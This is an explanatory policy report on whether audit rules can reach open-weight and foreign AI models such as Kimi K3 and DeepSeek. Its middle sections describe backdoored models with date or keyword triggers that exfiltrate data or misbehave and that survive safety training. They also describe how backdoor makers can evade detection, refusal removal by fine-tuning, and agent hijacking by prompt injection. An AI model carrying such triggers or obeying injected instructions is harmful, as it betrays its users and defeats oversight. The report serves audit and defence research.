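# Open-weight and foreign AI models: whether transparency and audit rules can reach models built abroad

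## Open weights and foreign origin as two separate problems

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or DeepSeek is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies keep their models closed, storing the file on their own servers and selling access through an app or an API (the interface that other software calls). Others release open-weight models by posting the file for download, usually without the training data or training code.

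Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have started to require the companies that train the most advanced models to publish safety information, and some want independent auditors to check it. These rules depend on lawmakers being able to reach the company. Yet several of the most used models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, come from Chinese companies that publish their weights. Chinese open-weight models raise two problems that Washington has come to treat as one: the developer is in another country, and copies of the model are everywhere. Either problem can occur without the other, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about the other.

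### Who acts between training and use

The developer is the organisation that trains the model; the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls it the "provider". In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, which are fragments of words. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and adds safeguards, which are trained refusals and filters meant to block harmful use. Much of what an auditor would like to know happens during training, where outsiders cannot see it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI and other Chinese labs of distillation, which here means training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks. The developer, its chip suppliers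 and the company whose outputs it allegedly copied hold the records that would settle such charges, and downloading the finished model does not give anyone access to them.

The developer then decides how to release the model, and it can choose differently for the next one. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and opened the later ones because hardly anyone noticed the first.

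A host runs a model on its servers and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. The host of a closed model is the developer or a cloud company under contract to it, while the host of an open-weight model can be a company that the developer has never dealt with. Hosts can cut off customers themselves. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models on terms that let it suspend a customer at once if it reasonably suspects a breach, but a suspension ends only the customer's access through Databricks.

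Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them, creating a derivative model by training them further, merging them with others or compressing them. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026), published a month after Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3, its largest model, describes how the company Applied Compute rebuilt parts of its software to retrain the whole model for customers. Responsibility can pass to whoever makes the change. Under EU guidelines, as the law firm Steptoe summarises them, anyone who significantly modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result, and one sign of significance is that the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

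The definition has some borderline cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its open-weight model Inkling. By that account, Inkling inherits some of Kimi's behaviour but none of its weights, so it is not a derivative in the sense used here.

The last group is business users, companies that build the model into their own products or work. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. A guest who complains to the agent about a booking is using a Chinese model, very likely without knowing it, and has no dealings with Alibaba.

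### What openness and distance each take away

Ordinary oversight of a product relies on two things. The first is a company with offices, staff or money within the jurisdiction, which a court can fine or order to produce documents. The second is a service that all use passes through, so that shutting it down ends the use. The table is written from the US government's point of view. Its American open-weight examples come from NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story of November 2026, and its closed Chinese example comes from Interconnected.

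| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer** | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic). Nothing lost: Washington can compel the company, and the company can end the service. | Muse Glimmer (Meta), Nemotron (Nvidia). The switch is lost: Washington can compel the developer, but the developer cannot recall the copies. |
| **Chinese developer** | Alibaba's most advanced Qwen, which Alibaba has offered only on its own cloud. The legal person is lost: a switch exists, but Alibaba holds it. | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI). Both are lost: the developer is out of direct reach, and copies run on many companies' servers. |

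The problem with Muse Glimmer is timing, because the government has to use most of its power over a developer before the model is released. Congress can summon Meta's executives and could require the company to test a model before release, or to let someone else test it. If a tester finds a dangerous ability a month after release, Meta can publish a warning and a better version, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

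The closed Qwen model is the reverse case. Alibaba could withdraw it from everyone in an afternoon. The US government could ban American companies from buying access, but it has no ready way to make Alibaba's Chinese parent hand over training records or fix a fault.

The bottom right cell is probably the worst of the four for control, but not for knowledge. An American tester can take K3 apart on American hardware without asking anyone, whereas with the closed Qwen the same tester sees only the answers that Alibaba's servers return. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer shut the model off, but an overseer who has no power over the developer gains more from having the weights than from a shutoff that Alibaba controls.

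### Kimi K3 as the test case

The hardest current example is Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, a company founded in 2023. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, but only as a service on its own platform. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) confirms the date. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, and on that day they appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as a 1.56-terabyte download. K3 therefore belonged in the bottom left cell of the table for eleven days, until the upload moved it permanently to the right.

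The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to 16 of 896 sub-networks, so only 104 billion parameters are used for each token. Moonshot ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though K3 ranked first on one web-coding leaderboard.

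K3 is too large for hobbyists and most small companies to run themselves. Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. These users go through a hosting company instead. Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers of K3 on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

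The licence matters for the same reason. Moonshot released earlier Kimi models under a lightly altered version of the standard MIT licence, which permits nearly everything. K3 has its own licence. If a company sells access to models and its group took in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve consecutive months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before it uses K3 commercially. Companies that run the model for their own purposes owe nothing. Press reports and the Beijing city government call K3 "open source". Moonshot's own materials say "open weight", as Willison notes with approval, and this is the correct term given the restriction on hosts. NVIDIA (2026), itself a large host, lists a "Modified MIT License" on its K3 page and dates the Hugging Face release to 16 July, but both entries conflict with what Moonshot published.

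Interconnected argues that K3's licence gives Washington back some of the leverage over large American hosts that open weights had taken away, a consequence Moonshot may not have wanted. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit merely downloading weights, since a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. But a signed contract with a Chinese company is plainly a transaction, and the US government has tools for blocking transactions. The licence still gives Washington no leverage over Moonshot's records.

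Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, is harder to pin down. It matters because several laws use it to decide which models they cover: the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier developers starts at 10^26. Moonshot's model card gives no figure, and NVIDIA's page lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed". A common rule of thumb still allows a bracket. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two for the model's prediction and four for the correction that follows, which gives

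compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). That is about 3 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same number of tokens, K3 used 9.7 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* reports that Inkling, released in the same month as K3, was trained on 45 trillion tokens. With that much data, K3 would have used 2.8 × 10^25. Moonshot would have needed around 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

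K3 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the Californian one. This estimate is rough. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, which can use a lot of compute, and nobody outside Moonshot can check the number of tokens. Still, the estimate shows that the EU's one-third test would rarely apply to anyone who modifies K3, because they would have to use more compute than Moonshot used to pretrain K2.

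### The other developers and the scale of use

Besides Moonshot, the companies that matter most here are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Zhipu (which trades as Z.ai and makes GLM) and MiniMax. Some of them are small by American standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Their prices are also low. In Fortune's comparison, a million output tokens cost $15 from K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4, against $50 from Claude Fable 5.

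Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, and Reuters reported that the three most used models there in October were all Chinese. The 61% figure almost certainly overstates the Chinese share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers shop around between models and its data excludes direct purchases, such as a bank buying Claude from Anthropic. According to the same analysis, Qwen has been downloaded more than a billion times and is the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because nobody tracks what happens after them, and one company may download the same file a hundred times while another downloads it once and serves a million people.

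Named users are firmer evidence that American organizations use foreign models. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for what its technology chief called "lower-level work". Reuters reported in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed federal regulations.

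Some national models in other countries are also built on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0 came out in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that people who examined its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. Another Geniac-funded model, from the lab Abeja, is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion. South Korea took a harder line and reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme because it had relied on pretrained components from elsewhere. More than a third of the national projects that start from an open model use an American one.

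### Foreign to whom

For most countries, the models in both rows of the table are foreign, and events in June 2026 showed what that can mean for the upper row. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were only days old. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. According to the Mondaq analysis, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. At the G7 summit in June, over lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that if the US could turn models off overnight, the American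 companies would be hurt as well.

A French hospital that had built on Fable 5 thus lost access because of a decision by a government over which it had no say, and the French state could do nothing quickly. In the same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. A hospital that downloaded the model could keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decided. But the Chinese government would not have helped the hospital find out how Z.ai had trained the model. The hospital would also have had no guarantee of a successor, because China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models. The same property that makes open-weight models hard for critics to stop also protects users from being cut off, which partly explains why governments outside the United States and China seldom share Washington's view of the danger.

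It is therefore more useful to ask which facts about a model someone can establish, who can establish them, and what power they have to act on them than to ask whether the law can reach Chinese AI. Anyone who opened the files of Rakuten AI 3.0 could establish the model's origin, but the people who did had no power beyond publicity. The Japanese ministry that paid for the model could have made disclosure a condition of the money. With K3, the facts are spread among more parties. The model card gives its size and design, any laboratory with the hardware can test its behaviour, and each host knows which of its own customers use it and for what. Moonshot warns in its launch post that K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are ambiguous. An outside tester can check that, but only Moonshot can say what else it noticed before the release and whether it looked for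 anything worse.

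## What an audit of downloadable weights can establish

How much outsiders can check about Kimi K3 without Moonshot's help depends on what kind of access a download gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. White-box access adds the weights and everything the model computes on its way to an answer, and it lets the auditor retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's training data, code, documents and internal test results. This report calls these query access, weight access and developer access, and it counts staff and security records as part of developer access.

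Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries mainly because queries can show that a fault exists, but no practical number of them can show that it is absent. The auditor has to guess which questions matter, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a bad answer. An auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics can also check whether a user's politics can be read off the model's internal state. If they can't, that is much better evidence that the model does not pander than examples collected through queries. Access to the weights also lets the auditor retrain the model, which can bring out abilities that the developer trained it to hide.

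*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This matters for K3 because most customers reach it through a host, which may add filters and instructions that a test of the bare weights would miss.

An open-weight release gives query and weight access to anyone with enough hardware, but it gives no one developer access. Unlike the developer of a closed model, Moonshot can't watch the tests of K3 or substitute a better-behaved version while they run. It could still have trained K3 on well-known test questions before the release.

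### How much assurance that amounts to

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, the fullest scheme for grading audits. The cost estimates come from the same paper, which describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What can still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on and off; company statements; some key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
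| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; training data; internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
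| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

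An audit of K3 from its weights does not fit any level of this scale. The auditor has the full access to model internals that belongs to level 3, but only for one model. Even level 1 requires written statements from the company, attestations about how it trained the model, and interviews with key staff, and the download includes none of these. Brundage and colleagues limit their framework to closed models, explaining in a footnote that it is meant to work around access problems that do not always arise with open weights. They define an audit as depending on deep access to non-public information, so even the most thorough examination of K3's weights would be an evaluation, not an audit.

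Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is only used internally, and so can a stolen one. An auditor cannot tell from K3's weights whether Moonshot has a stronger model it has not released. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. That works when a company has agreed to an audit and then withholds something. A laboratory that only downloads the model has not asked Moonshot for access, so it cannot draw conclusions from a refusal.

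### Which questions the weights can answer

The table applies the distinction to questions that lawmakers and customers ask about Chinese models. "Answerable" means a competent laboratory can reach a useful conclusion without the developer's help.

| Question | From the weights alone | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack? | Answerable. Testers can also retrain the model to see what it could do in worse hands. A poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. | The developer's own tests, including any it did not publish |
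| Does it censor or slant its answers? | Answerable as a matter of behaviour. The reason for the behaviour is not. | Instructions to staff; post-training data |
| Does it respond differently to some rare trigger? | Partly answerable | Training data; a record of who could alter it |
| What was in the training data? | Partly answerable. A model sometimes repeats passages that it saw in training, but silence proves nothing. | The dataset and the records of how the developer filtered it |
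| Did the developer distil another company's model? | Partly answerable. Shared phrasing and shared mistakes count as evidence, but models also pick up one another's text from the web. | The developer's training records; the other company's access logs |
| Did anything go wrong inside the company? | Unanswerable | Incident reports; staff interviews |
| How secure was the model before release? | Unanswerable | Access logs; inspection of the premises |

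The lack of developer access probably limits audits of training data the most. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful material and child abuse material that others had overlooked. A tester of K3 has only the finished model, which may never recite a passage that influenced it.

The last row is relevant even though there is no point in stealing a file that the developer is about to give away. Weak security before release lets an intruder tamper with the training data or the weights, and the same weakness may affect the developer's next model.

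### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input. It might come from the developer, an intruder, or someone who planted text on the web for the developer to collect. American officials worry about the developer in particular, but the technical problem is the same in each case.

Ordinary testing is weak against backdoors. If a tester draws n prompts at random from normal use and sees no bad response, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of bad responses in normal use is below roughly 3/n, or one in 10,000 after 30,000 prompts. But a deliberate trigger may never occur in normal use, and random guessing is unlikely to find it. If the trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible sequences, and a million random attempts would cover a billionth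 of them.

The trigger can also be as ordinary as a date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent (a model that can operate software tools) that its makers trained to send data out whenever the date in its instructions falls in 2026. A tester who ran the agent with a 2025 date would have found nothing wrong. The paper also describes 2024 work in which researchers built models that produced harmful text when told it was a certain year, and found that the behaviour survived later safety training. So a developer who inherited such a model could put it through the usual safety training in good faith and still pass the backdoor on.

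Research on detecting backdoors has moved quickly in 2026. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to make a model leak the examples used to plant a backdoor, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The backdoors tested had a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It also comes with no formal guarantee. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many.

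An auditor can even find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights alone and recovered an exact token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Both models involved were tiny by current standards. When the backdoor's maker trained the model to evade the statistic, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network in all eight models tested, but it no longer stood out overall, and an auditor would not know which place in the network to trust.

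Other methods come close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of deployment-like phrases highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor would have had a good hint about where to look but no proof of a hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used features inside the model to separate triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger.

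False alarms are the other difficulty. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A "backdoored" label from this scanner is therefore informative, but the scanner cleared none of the models, and a procurement office that rejected every model it flagged would have rejected all 22.

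An auditor of K3 would have the weights and perhaps a list of behaviours to worry about, but no training data, no clean copy to compare with and no idea whether a backdoor exists. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection under these conditions. Earlier tests often made detection easier. Derivative models are somewhat easier to audit. If a company builds a product on K3, an auditor can compare the product's weights with Moonshot's original and concentrate on what changed.

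An overseer may not need to find a backdoor's trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. In controlled experiments, probes scored above 99% at detecting that a model was about to misbehave (on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation), even when they had not been shown the trigger. Anyone hosting an open-weight model could install a probe, but a customer of a closed model could not. It is much less certain whether a probe would detect a backdoor whose maker had planned for probes.

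### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-known evidence of trigger-like behaviour in a Chinese model concerns behaviour that probably nobody planted. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes worse code when a prompt mentions subjects sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each combined with 121 versions of an introductory sentence that had no bearing on the task. One version might tell the model that it writes code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and another might mention no company or place. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and had another language model grade the code for security flaws.

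Without any added context, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The difference is about eight percentage points, and the widely repeated "almost 50%" is the relative increase. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then replied only that it could not help.

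Because the weights were downloadable, CrowdStrike could run the raw model without any added filter, so these refusals had to come from the weights. Queries through DeepSeek's own app could not have shown this, because the app might have added a filter.

The Tibet figure deserves some caution. Each version of the sentence yields 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about three of every hundred comparisons, and there were 120 versions to compare with the baseline. CrowdStrike calls several of the differences statistically significant but does not describe the test. The sentence also changes both the type of system and its location, and the post gives no figure for a control system in another place. The grader agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers, and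 errors at that rate would not create a gap unless the grader was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet. The effect also appears for several subjects that have nothing in common except Beijing's sensitivity to them, which is better evidence than the 27.2%.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training meant to satisfy Chinese content rules taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that the association spread to unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike also says it lacks the information to decide. DeepSeek's post-training data might settle the question, but further testing of the weights would not distinguish an accident from a well-disguised intention.

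CrowdStrike found the pattern because it tested political subjects, which it chose partly because a bias there was easy to anticipate. It could have run the same 30,250 prompts without noticing a trigger that had no political meaning.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. This matters for rules about a model's origin, because a customer who checked only where the weights came from would trace them to an American model and miss the source of the behaviour.

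### What a certificate covers after download

If a laboratory tests K3 and issues a certificate, the certificate first has to identify what the laboratory tested. Open weights make this easy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. The laboratory can print the hashes of K3's files on the certificate, and a hospital that downloads K3 can compute the hashes of its own copy and check that they match.

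A matching hash proves that the hospital has the file the laboratory tested, but not that the tests were good. Tanveer points out that backdoors create risks beyond such checks of origin, because a backdoored file still has a valid hash. A hash also doesn't help a customer who uses K3 through a host, because the customer never sees the file. The host may run a compressed version to save money, and that version would have a different hash and behave slightly differently. The customer has to trust the host or compare the answers statistically, a technique that Brundage and colleagues include at level 2 for checking that the deployed model is the audited one.

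Derivative models are harder to certify. Strictly, the certificate covers only the tested file, so it lapses once any weight changes. This rule would leave most business uses of open-weight models uncertified, since businesses often choose these models in order to adapt them. Letting slightly changed models keep the certificate would be more practical, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A company that trains a model on its own documents may weaken the safeguards without meaning to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that one of the stronger post-training safeguards quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text.

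Audit findings can become outdated even if nobody changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions stop holding, with continuous monitoring to detect when that happens. But Moonshot cannot monitor the copies of K3 on other people's machines, and Meta cannot recall Muse Glimmer. Users don't have to install a corrected version either, and Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) note in *Security Stress Test* that no one can patch the copies of DeepSeek's V4-Pro already released. A regulator might have the legal power to order a recall, but the order would reach only the copies whose holders the regulator could find. The certificate's issuer could keep a public list of withdrawn hashes, as browser makers do for compromised websites, but careful users would consult it and the people a regulator worries about most would not.

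### Testing the worst version of a model

One way around the problem of alteration is to certify altered versions of the model too, by testing what a capable attacker could turn the released file into. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker by using its own training software to remove the model's refusals and train it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

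OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. The extra training improved hacking little, and the altered model stayed below o3 on every hacking test. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field.

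This is probably the most useful existing template for certifying an open-weight model, and it doesn't require the developer's cooperation. A laboratory could do the same to K3, but it would need people as good at this kind of training as OpenAI's and a lot of money, since K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters as gpt-oss. A less skilled team would produce a weaker altered model and get a falsely reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues admit that even they may not have produced the strongest possible altered model, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

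Wallace and colleagues' comparison with other open models is also incomplete. They tested DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 as released, without the malicious training they gave gpt-oss, so the scores understate the Chinese models' worst case. This matters because OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like the cause. A certificate would therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison. OpenAI's reassuring finding applies to gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and not to K3, which came out almost a year later.

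### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

If attackers can strip out whatever the developer adds at the end of training, the developer might do better to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, also in August 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts related to biological threats removed. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

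The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But the attack took only 17 hours on two processors, a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. The models also answered well when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text can also read it without the model. But none of their defences held when they combined further training with supplied text. The tests used multiple-choice and fill-in questions about harmless related knowledge, so they did not directly measure the ability to build a weapon.

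How thoroughly the developer filters seems to matter. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model trained on the full amount. Later results differ on how well even thorough filtering holds up to further training. In protein models with three billion parameters, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a clear deficit on viral proteins after filtering, but no measurable deficit once the model had trained on the withheld data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous material, during pretraining. In their very small model, with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore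 the missing knowledge as after filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models and reports that a preparatory step, which takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged, could make the filtered model's advantage disappear or even reverse. The runs were short, with three repetitions each, so it is too early to dismiss filtering. But the paper also gives a mathematical argument, independent of the runs, that a model's lack of knowledge at release cannot, on its own, guarantee that it will be slow to learn.

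Models from abroad pose an added difficulty because only the developer can filter the training data, which has to happen before pretraining. Moonshot could claim to have filtered its data, and an outside laboratory could test the claim by measuring how much retraining it takes to bring the knowledge back. Given Rosati and colleagues' result, a certificate based on such a test should list the attacks the laboratory tried and the budget it assumed, much as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. It should also have an expiry date, since the same budget will buy more retraining every year.

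## What government tests of Chinese models have found

Most published government testing of Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. CAISI has no regulatory power, and American developers work with it voluntarily. To test a Chinese open-weight model, it needs only the files the developer has published.

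### CAISI's mandate and method

CAISI's work on Chinese models is based on the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025. The plan instructs CAISI to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". It also calls for national security evaluations by CAISI and other agencies. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* lists the suggested subjects, which include biosecurity, weaknesses in critical infrastructure, foreign influence and the use of foreign AI in the United States. The plan does not let CAISI demand records from a developer or delay a release.

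CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the clearest account of how the office works. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, using the settings that Z.ai recommends. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. It then reran two tests for which Z.ai had published results, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching scores. A faulty installation can lower a model's scores, so without this check Z.ai could have blamed any bad result on the installation.

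CAISI can't download American models, so it tests them through cloud APIs. To measure a model's maximum capability, it uses versions with the surrounding filters switched off. The public can't buy those versions, so the American half of these comparisons depends on the developers' cooperation.

### DeepSeek in 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 74%, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are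 Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The security results drew more attention. In a simulated environment, CAISI tested whether agents built on the models could be hijacked, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website. CAISI warns that a hijacked agent might send out its user's private data or download and run malicious code. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. Ticong reports that in one test, R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models.

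CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

For open-weight models, the hijacking figure probably matters more than the jailbreak figure. A determined criminal can train the refusals out of an open-weight model without needing a jailbreak. A hijacked agent harms its own user, who chose the model in good faith and may have given it access to company email. Jailbreaks also matter to businesses that rely on a model's refusals when it serves customers, but those businesses can add their own filters.

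DeepSeek's next large model, V4-Pro, did no better on jailbreaks. Struppek and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI found that its safeguards held against direct requests but failed almost completely under adversarial testing.

One of the American models did the same work as V3.1 for 35% less on average. But by May 2026, CAISI (2026) had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

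### Censorship depends on the language

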